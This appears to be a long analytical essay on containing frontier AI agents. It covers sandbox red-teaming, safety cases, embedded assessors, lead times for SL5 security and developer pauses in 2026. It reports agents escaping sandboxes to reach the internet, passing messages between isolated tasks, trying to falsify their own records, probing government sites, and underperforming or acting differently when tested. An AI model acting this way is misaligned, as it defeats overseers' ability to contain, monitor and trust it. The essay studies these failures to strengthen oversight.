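Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It says that better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and get more access. It concludes that the benefits increasingly justify using agents, as long as developers can make the products safe. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells agents. The argument also relies most on the likelihood of failure, which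 is hard to estimate for a new model. Withholding a connection from an agent limits the damage even if that estimate is wrong.

Developers currently apply the strictest isolation before a model starts useful work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, places sandbox containment in the research stage. For use inside the company, it emphasises alignment tests and close monitoring. Early isolation makes sense because unfinished models may not have completed their safety training, but a finished model then gets wider access partly because of how it behaved in tests.

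How much usefulness a model loses when isolated depends on its task. A model that searches for mathematical proofs can work with no connection, because a simple program can check its answer. A coding agent can work on an offline copy of a project and return a proposed change, but someone has to inspect the change before running it, because the change is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense. An agent that handles customer complaints needs current records and a way to reply, so its developer has to rely more on narrow permissions and monitoring.

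## Testing whether containment is still adequate

OpenAI paused a large training run after the Hugging Face break-in, tightened its security, and restarted the run on 28 August 2026. Twenty-three days later, another agent escaped containment. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the agent was working on an information-search task without permission to use the internet, but managed to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI blamed a gap in its network restrictions and stopped running its most capable models. Before restarting, it wanted to confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a protection).

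The August requirements had already called for regular test attacks on the containment barriers, though OpenAI was still introducing some of the measures. A developer can therefore have a testing programme and still miss a way out of containment. How much a test reveals depends on who runs it, how hard they try and what they are told to look for.

### Choosing a strong enough tester

Developers should test a barrier with an attacker at least as capable as the system it has to contain. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench results show that a developer who tested only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have cleared 21 of the 22 pieces of software, even though Astra could break at least nine of those 21.

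This rule is hard to follow for the newest model, because nothing stronger exists to test its barrier. The model could attack its own barrier, but then it would be trying to escape before anyone knew whether the barrier worked. As a precaution, testers can put a copy of the barrier inside a stricter enclosure, such as separate computers with no outside connection, so that a model that gets past the copy is still contained. The copy has to include every shared service that the real environment uses, or the test will miss escape routes through those services.

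A developer can also give a weaker tester advantages that the contained model won't have, such as the sandbox's source code, a map of the network and far more computing power. UK AISI's tests with a higher token limit suggest that extra computing power can make up for some missing skill, but nobody knows how much is enough to match the next model. Testing at intervals during training helps keep the skill gap small, because each unfinished version can attack the sandbox before training continues, and the next version should be only a little stronger.

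The model testing a barrier also has to try its best, because one that holds back would make a weak barrier look strong. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in November that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, though that is not the same as holding back in a break-in test.

Engineers can estimate how many flaws a model has missed in a sandbox by planting some of their own. Suppose they plant 20 in a copy of the sandbox, and the model finds 18 of them along with nine real flaws that nobody knew about. The model seems to find about 90% of the flaws, so there were probably about ten real ones, with one still to be found. The estimate is too optimistic if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones. It also fails if the model can recognise the planted flaws, because it could report those and leave out others.

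### OpenAI's attacks on its own barriers

Before it resumed frontier training in October, OpenAI used large amounts of compute to have its strongest models attack the company's training and evaluation environments. The agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. A test that counted only escapes would have missed the communication between tasks, even though communication between agents was a large part of what went wrong in July.

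OpenAI resumed frontier training with the offline environment and several layers of isolation in place. The flaws it found are good evidence that the testers were strong enough to be useful, but much weaker evidence that few flaws remain, since a first search usually finds the easiest ones. A later search with equal or greater effort would be more reassuring if it found almost nothing.

OpenAI announced another round on 2 November, in which researchers from the security company Cathedral Systems will work alongside OpenAI's staff and use its models to attack its defences. Outsiders may think of approaches that employees would not, though both groups may share some blind spots if they depend on the same models. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and considers this crucial for protection to keep up with capability. If that happens,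 it will matter even more whether the models test defences as well as they can.

Anthropic completed a related goal in October 2026. The goal was to develop red-teaming, probably heavily automated, that would contribute more than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. But the goal concerned safeguards against misuse, such as the classifiers that block help with weapons, so reaching it is only weak evidence about whether an agent could leave a sandbox.

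Containment is harder to test in this way. An automated tester can try thousands of ways around a refusal, and a program can quickly check whether the model gave a forbidden answer. But a successful escape attempt may damage real systems, so every attempt has to run in a safe copy of the environment. Developers also can't easily compare their automated tests with attacks by hundreds of outsiders, because few outsiders get to attack an internal training system.

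### What a clean result proves

If a tester makes n independent attempts to escape and all of them fail, the result is still reasonably consistent with a chance of success per attempt as high as about 3/n, for large n. This limit comes from setting the chance that all n attempts fail, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solving for p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Failed attempts in the test | Highest plausible chance per attempt | Escapes this would allow in 1,000,000 attempts |
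|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

To support a claim that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, a developer would need about three million failures in a row. No human team could make that many serious attempts, so automated testers have an advantage here. But attempts by one model are not independent, so a long run of failures is weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would be.

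When a test finds no escape route, the result applies only to the barrier, tester and effort involved. It becomes weaker evidence when engineers add a service or change a setting, and weaker again when a better model arrives. A successful escape is more conclusive because it proves that a route exists. Developers therefore learn most from results that make them look bad, which gives a company under commercial pressure a reason to test less thoroughly than it should.

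### Safety cases and what reopens them

Someone has to keep track of which test results still apply, and one way is to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and proposes them for both company policy and government regulation.

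*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how to start a safety case for an AI system. The developer first states how it has set up the system and where the system will run. It then replaces the vague claim that the system won't cause a catastrophe with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the weights leaving the server. Next it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that people cannot steal the weights. In the rest of the safety case, the developer argues that the unacceptable outcomes will not happen.

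The table gives an invented example for the training of a coding agent.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Event that voids the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are very unlikely to reach the internet | The developer's strongest model failed in 10,000 attempts | The agent in training is no better at hacking than the tester | The agent beats the tester on a test of breaking sandboxes |
| Agents cannot pass messages to one another | Engineers searched every shared service for channels | The list of shared services is complete | Someone adds a service or finds one missing from the list |
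| Staff can stop a run within an hour | Monthly drills, including at night | Somebody always answers a serious alert | An alert passes its deadline unanswered |

The last column lets staff keep using the document after they have approved it. In the first row, the sandbox is unchanged and no test has failed, but the evidence no longer supports the claim because the agent has improved. If the assumption weren't written down, the developer might keep citing those 10,000 attempts for a model that the tester no longer resembles.

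OpenAI adopted part of this approach eight days after the September escape. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

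According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's guidelines require the case to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. A person from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The chief scientist and senior leaders from research and safety review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

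Several of the rules apply after training has started. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Teams must keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, a sensible response to the agents that tried to falsify their own records in July. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate a plan for pausing all affected runs at once. OpenAI was reportedly still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them within weeks.

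A weakness of this arrangement is that somebody has to recognise the voiding event. New services and failed drills are easy to spot, but a model may get better at hacking between tests without anyone noticing. Safety cases can also become routine paperwork, as happened with the documents that Orange Book evaluators demanded. The dissent report should make this less likely, provided its author has enough time and does not depend on the training team for promotion.

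Anthropic relies more on scheduled reports. Its February 2026 policy committed it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how its models' abilities, the main threats and its safeguards relate to each other and how much risk remains. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must also discuss how the new model changes the analysis.

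Scheduled reviews happen even if nobody has noticed a problem, but an outdated argument can stay in place for months between them. At the growth rate UK AISI estimated, the length of cyber tasks models can complete would grow about 2.4-fold in six months. OpenAI's rule can prompt a review sooner because a new flaw reopens the case immediately. The two methods would work well together, with a fixed date for each review and a list of events that bring it forward. Risk Reports also have the advantage that outsiders can read them, whereas OpenAI's guidelines provide for internal review and access for auditors.

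### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders can seldom check a developer's account of its own containment. After the September escape, the research organisation Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Kahn wrote that OpenAI had not answered questions about this. Outsiders may find such traces on the internet, but they need the company's internal records to learn which agent left them and why its sandbox allowed the activity.

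*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that developers let independent assessors work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already accept on-site inspectors. The assessors could attack the sandboxes, interview staff and read incident records. They would check whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether anyone responds to alerts, whether agents can get past their permissions, and whether models behave well throughout development.

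AI companies have tried testing containment on a small scale. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was the second attempt. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

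That investigation also shows why the length of a visit matters. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on site, then invited them back twice. The second time, it gave them a more complete set of transcripts, after their draft had pointed out what was missing. A fixed two-day visit would have ended before they received that set.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving assessors access. An assessor may see trade secrets by accident, and a competitor could gain a lot from even a short description of a training method. A developer may also fear that assessors will find something that damages its reputation or leads to a lawsuit. Staff who help the assessors have less time for other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the assessors, keeping them away from unrelated projects, and requiring them to wait before they join a competitor.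 Standard contracts could reduce the legal work.

Some of these precautions could weaken the assessment. A supervisor may discourage staff from speaking openly, and a company could describe an awkward system as unrelated to the review. The proposal therefore makes access the default and requires the company to give a specific reason for refusing a request. Assessors would keep control of their text and publish detailed findings at least every three months. The company could remove only sensitive information, and the assessors would state whether those cuts affected their conclusions. They would take unresolved concerns to the company's board and, in time, the most serious ones to a government body.

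The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded assessments, and Anthropic's has promised an ongoing arrangement. Continuous access is particularly useful for testing containment because sandboxes change between visits. But one or two assessors cannot inspect everything that thousands of agents do, and assessors who stay for years may become reluctant to criticise colleagues they see every day. Rotating assessors would help reduce this reluctance, though new ones would need time to learn the systems.

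### Good behaviour is not a strong barrier

Most of these tests measure whether a system could get out, but OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face break-in tested whether a model would try. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the original cyber test and added honeypots, tempting targets meant to show whether a model will attack them. It ran the simulation without the safeguards it applies to its public products. Sol often attacked the surrounding infrastructure. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks by legitimate means.

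In a second test, OpenAI placed models in ordinary office tasks at the point where an automatic reviewer had just refused an action. A model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer alternative, and failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weak setting to bypass the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the review.

Good behaviour reduces the number of escapes. The chance of an escape in a run is the chance that the agent tries, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If agents try in 56% of runs, as Sol did in the simulation, and the barrier stops 99% of attempts, an average of about 56 agents will escape in 10,000 runs. If agents try in only one run in 10,000, an average of fewer than one will escape, even if the barrier stops only half of attempts.

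But the second arrangement is safe only as long as the agents keep behaving well. Further training, or malicious instructions on a web page, could change their behavior despite Astra's record. If the agents then attempted an escape in 10% of runs, the weak barrier would let out about 500 agents in 10,000 runs, and the strong one about ten.

In a barrier test, the developer can order a model to attack and see how far it gets, but a behaviour test has to leave the choice to the model, so the result may depend on whether the model thinks the situation is real. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks training teams to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. A model that did so could pass every honeypot test and act differently in a real run.

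OpenAI released Astra with monitors that can stop its work automatically, rather than relying on the model's good behaviour alone. OpenAI wants future models to behave well enough that these monitors never have to act. If it succeeds, it will need planted violations or drills to check whether the monitors still work, because months without an alert could mean either that the models are behaving well or that the monitors have stopped detecting violations.

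## Lead times, safety margins and pauses in development

When a test shows that a barrier is too weak, the developer needs time to build a better one. The lead time, from deciding on a protection to having it working, may be a day for a change to a network setting, but it is years for a secure chip or a shielded building. If a model will become dangerous before the protection is ready, the developer has to stop development or continue with too little protection.

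### How early the work has to start

Suppose capability doubles every T months, protection takes L months to build, and tests come every E months. In the worst case, a model reaches the level that should start the work just after a test, and nobody notices until the next one. The protection is then ready L + E months after the model reached that level, and in the meantime capability has doubled (L + E)/T times. To be ready at the threshold, the developer therefore has to start when capability is at this fraction of it:

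2^(−(L + E)/T)

With T = 6, L = 18 and E = 3, capability doubles 3.5 times, so work has to begin when capability is at about 9% of the threshold. The table shows how this percentage changes with different values.

| Capability doubles every | Time to build | Time between tests | Start work at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 3 months | 9% of the threshold |
| 6 months | 18 months | 1 month | 11% |
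| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 35% |
| 6 months | 30 months | 3 months | 2% |
| 4.7 months | 18 months | 3 months | 5% |

Testing every month instead of every three months helps very little here. Cutting the building time from 18 months to six helps much more.

These figures are illustrative, because there is no single unit for dangerous capability. If the threshold were completing hacking tasks that take an expert 100 hours, a developer that needs 18 months would have to start when models can manage tasks of about nine hours. One that needs 30 months would have to start at about two hours, when the danger might still seem remote and the expense hard to justify.

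The formula also assumes smooth growth, so it fails when capability jumps suddenly. For example, Astra scored ten times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's Sandbox Bench. If that score measured capability directly, the rise would equal 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months of growth at T = 6. METR tested Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI published Astra's score in September. A developer that had planned its new sandbox around the average rate would have been more than a year late.

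### The margins developers have used

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from better tools and fine-tuning. Anthropic meant its warning signs to leave a buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous.

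The time that buffer gave depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grew tenfold a year, a sixfold increase would take about nine months. But a model could fall just short of the warning level at one test and reach almost four times that level by the next. That would leave a factor of only 1.5, or about two months at the same rate, which might be enough time to finish safeguards already under construction but not to design new ones.

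Under its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A model was expected to pass these "early warning" tests well before it reached a Critical Capability Level. When a model passed, the company would draw up a response plan, so most of the work on safeguards might still remain to be done at that point. The alert thresholds in Google's current framework have a similar purpose.

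Frequent testing also has a drawback, because a hurried test may miss the warning sign. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six, saying that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality attempts to draw out a model's abilities. The longer interval seems reasonable provided the developer starts building protections earlier to make up for it, since the interval matters little when protections take years to build.

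These margins were mostly designed to cover the gap between tests, not the time needed to build safeguards. Anthropic gave longer notice that it expected to eventually need security that could stop states from stealing model weights, especially if AI dramatically accelerated research, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic said in autumn 2026 that it had met its own threshold for such acceleration. Early notice helps only if work on the safeguards starts at about the same time.

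### Why the SL5 Standard begins with buildings

SL5 is RAND's security level for resisting the most capable states. The March 2026 draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts with the parts of SL5 that developers have to plan years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029. Most of the other controls, which organisations can adopt faster, will come in later versions.

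The buildings come first because an ordinary office is hard to make secure. All equipment connected to protected models has to sit inside "Red Zones", whose walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier. The rules prohibit wireless devices, as well as windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and separate power equipment stops anyone from learning about the computations by measuring the electricity supply. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people have to be present at all times.

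The network inside these zones has no connection to the outside. It can link several sites through encrypted lines, but the weights stay in smaller "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building. Each enclave physically limits how fast data can leave it, and staff have to carry any larger transfer on encrypted storage media. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether these restrictions could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. If a company discovered this problem after building the data centres, it would be very expensive to fix.

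Hardware is the second item with a long lead time. The draft calls for AI chips that protect a model even when an intruder controls the computer around them. Each chip would control access to its own memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips and run only approved code. Current products do not meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a separate processor for some of this protection, and commercial suppliers generally exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Buyers need to bring these requirements to the manufacturer while it is still designing the chip.

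Staff vetting also takes time to set up, because thorough vetting requires investigators, legal advice and a system for monitoring employees. The draft sets five grades of sensitivity, with the deepest checks for people who handle model weights. It leaves open whether a private company can ever vet people well enough without government help.

The draft has a significant gap on containment. It notes that a misaligned model might sabotage research or copy itself out, but leaves measures specifically against this to a later version. The isolated network and the limit on outgoing data would still help, as would the rule that experiments written by AI models must run with few privileges in confined environments outside the enclaves.

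The target date may also be too late. SL5 is mainly intended for a company close to fully automating AI research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI met that goal and SL5 arrived at the end of 2029, the protection would be 21 months late. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that without a special effort, SL5 would probably come after automated AI research.

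### Paying for the option in advance

The SL5 Task Force, which produced the draft, wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to work under these conditions now. In the earlier illustration, preparation that cuts the remaining work from 30 months to six lets a developer postpone the final decision from 2% of the threshold to 35%. By then it would know much more about whether it needs the protection, but it would have had to pay for the buildings and chip designs long before.

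Nevo makes a similar case for public funding. Developing the tools for SL5 does not by itself slow AI research, since nobody has to use them yet. Full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, so he suggests starting with small prototypes that can run models but not train them from scratch. If tests after training showed that a model was unexpectedly dangerous, its developer could move it to a prototype as an emergency measure. This is a good way to prepare for sudden jumps in capability, because a finished prototype is useful even when the forecast was wrong.

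Even with the option to switch to SL5, a company under commercial pressure may keep deciding that it doesn't need to yet, especially if its rivals have not switched. The option may also lose value if attackers find a way around a chip design that took four years to develop.

### OpenAI's pauses

A pause is what remains when protection is late. If work starts when capability is at a fraction x of the threshold, the model arrives after T × log₂(1/x) months, and the protection is late by

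L − T × log₂(1/x) months.

Suppose capability doubles every six months (T = 6) and a protection takes 18 months to put in place (L = 18). A developer that starts work on the protection when capability is at 25% of the threshold will reach the threshold in 12 months, six months before the protection is ready. To avoid the gap, the developer would have to hold capability at the threshold for those six months.

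The developers' actual pauses in 2026 were shorter and covered only some of their work.

| Developer | What it stopped | Conditions for restarting | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Hardened and tested research systems, with wider monitoring | After two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs to check the safeguards, and more evidence of alignment | 28 August |
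| OpenAI, from 20 September | One run at first, then all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Proof that staff had closed the gap, and more red-teaming | Announced 23 October |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next generation of models | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | January at the earliest |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the company's first in development over safety. The pause was partial, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems before other work. On 1 September, OpenAI had restarted a large run but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones.

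Three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent reached the internet again. OpenAI stopped the affected run, and by 26 September it had extended the pause to other work with its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI's September conditions were easier to check than its August ones, which had required better safeguards and more evidence but left the company to judge how much was enough.

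Press accounts connected this second pause with different events. Condon (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites during the summer. In its report, as quoted by IANS, OpenAI gave the internet escape as the reason. The company also told reporters it expected to pause again as AI develops.

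On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. This pause was longer than the two-week pause in the summer and seems to have achieved more, because OpenAI used it to replace the live internet with an offline copy and to test the new barriers by attacking them. However, both pauses began only after something had gone wrong.

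### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks that was not a response to any incident. News reports disagreed about what the delay covered. Ortutay (2026) wrote in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic was delaying training. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic would wait six extra weeks before a public release and limit employees' use of the model.

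Amodei's essay describes three separate decisions at Anthropic, and only the one about training involves a six-week pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that Anthropic put off the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In a second passage, which Johnson quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, but he does not give a number of weeks. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

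The restriction on internal use matters most for containment because it affects a model that already exists. The pretraining delay mainly gives Anthropic time to improve security before it creates the next model's weights, and to work on that model's alignment. Improving security first is the right order, but six weeks is less than 5% of a 30-month building project. The delay allows time for better access controls and monitoring, but almost none for new buildings or chips.

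Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic is sacrificing by pausing. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to do much damage. But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models, which is harder to explain as ordinary scheduling.

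### Proposals to slow capability itself

If developers can't build protection faster, they can try to lengthen the doubling time, T. In the first illustration, increasing T from six months to 12 would let them start work at 30% of the threshold instead of 9%.

Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop its successor. Nolan contrasts this with the 14-day wait that Anthropic will try on its own. Waiting would give staff time to test a model before it influences the next one, but 14 days is short given that some incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for months.

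Amodei describes two ways to slow the wider industry: limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or blocking models that lack safeguards to match their capabilities. According to Johnson, Amodei is more enthusiastic about the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. It also fits the lead-time problem better, because it delays only developers that started work on their safeguards too late.

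On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

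Lower perplexity means better prediction. To calculate it, testers multiply together the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, take the nth root for n tokens, and divide 1 by the result. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

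Containment standards lack a shared measure that developers could all use, and perplexity could provide one. It is also fairly predictable before a training run, because prediction error tends to fall regularly as developers increase model size, data and computing power. A company could therefore estimate when it would reach the next limit and start building safeguards in time.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He expects that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

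The last objection is especially serious for containment. A perplexity limit could shift effort towards reinforcement learning, which most needs a strong barrier because half-trained models run code during it. Developers could still use perplexity as an early warning, alongside direct tests of hacking and escape, but a limit on perplexity alone would not cover the abilities that containment has to withstand.

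### Whether a lone pause helps less careful developers

The usual objection to one company pausing alone is that it would lose its lead to a careless one, which would then build the dangerous system anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

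Competitors sometimes carry on when one developer pauses. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Governments may not want to slow down either. Condon quotes President Trump saying in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

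A comment under StanislavKrym's post uses a numerical example to argue against a careful company stopping alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the careful company gets there first, and a 60% chance if someone else does. If the careful company has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If it drops out, the chance falls to 60%.

But suppose the company only delays briefly, which lowers its chance of being first from 50% to 45%. The overall chance of a good outcome stays at 70% if the delay raises the chance of a good outcome when the company is first from 80% to a little over 82%. Fixing a serious weakness in containment could plausibly do that. These probabilities are guesses, but the objection is clearly much weaker against a six-week delay than against stopping for good.

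The objection also depends on the leader keeping its lead if it doesn't pause. If a rival is six to 12 months behind, a six-week delay shortens the lead by about 12% to 23%, whereas someone who steals the weights can catch up at once. And if an agent escapes and attacks another company, the developer's lead over a less careful competitor doesn't help the victim.

Some critics doubt that the lead is worth so much. Amodei argues that a safety-minded company at the front can pull others towards better practices, but acknowledges that a company behind the leaders can also do this to some extent. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites this concession against him and argues that Anthropic's race to the front encourages others to race as well, and that its safety practices are too weak to make up for this.

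Pachocki thinks building defences against dangerous AI is a reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. But he wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Kahn reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety requirements. Events in 2026 partly support this hope. OpenAI paused twice and Anthropic then delayed its next model, though neither waited for the other to agree.

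The objection is strongest for protections with the longest lead times. A company can stop for a few weeks to repair a sandbox and remain competitive, but hardly any company could wait alone for two years while builders finish an SL5 data centre. For protections that take this long, a company has to either start work years before the danger is certain or rely on an agreement or law that makes its competitors wait too.

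## Who can change the rules

AI systems keep improving, so someone has to be able to update a containment standard quickly. But anyone who can tighten a rule quickly can usually relax it just as quickly. Most rules on AI containment are company policies, so the people with this power work for the company the rules restrain.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The company's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 from July as current.

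The early revisions tightened some rules and loosened others. Version 2.0, in October 2024, added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. It also removed a promise to protect models under the ASL-2 security standard against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers. Anthropic said it removed the promise because no model stored under ASL-2 had reached a dangerous level.

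Anthropic also reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late, just as version 2.0 doubled the interval between tests to six months. The longer interval may be sensible, but Anthropic itself extended the deadline it had missed.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 2.2, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 threat model, took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic explained each change in a public log, so outsiders could at least see what it had relaxed.

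After all these revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the company's central promise to have adequate safeguards in place before training or releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The table compares the two approaches, using Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and GovAI's commentary.

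| Subject | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for more capable models | Anthropic's own commitments | Modest company plans, listed beside stronger recommendations for the whole industry |
| Future safety levels | Numbered ASLs | The argument a developer should be able to make about risk; ASL labels only for existing safeguards |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and release | No general promise to pause |
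| Future work | No public list of goals | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which are not binding |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports that also judge the overall level of risk |

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed its thresholds, and it did not think one company could reach a security level like SL5 alone. Competitors were also free to ignore the policy. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic also considered defining the higher safety levels in a way it could easily meet, but rejected this as against the spirit of the policy.

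GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The two commentators first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive on closer reading. They think being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company would not follow in practice.

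The old promise was also weaker than many readers believed. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if others did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and promises to raise them only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

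GovAI still sees drawbacks. Without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and doing so would attract less public attention. Other companies may cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Some people who thought the promise was binding have lost trust in Anthropic's other commitments. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have made less demanding promises unconditionally, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals.

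Events since February support both sides. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November, although its policy no longer contained a general promise to do so (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But Anthropic chose when to pause and can choose when to resume. The public goals also seem to motivate staff. Anthropic finished its red-teaming goal almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, but it had set that goal itself and built the comparison that showed it had succeeded.

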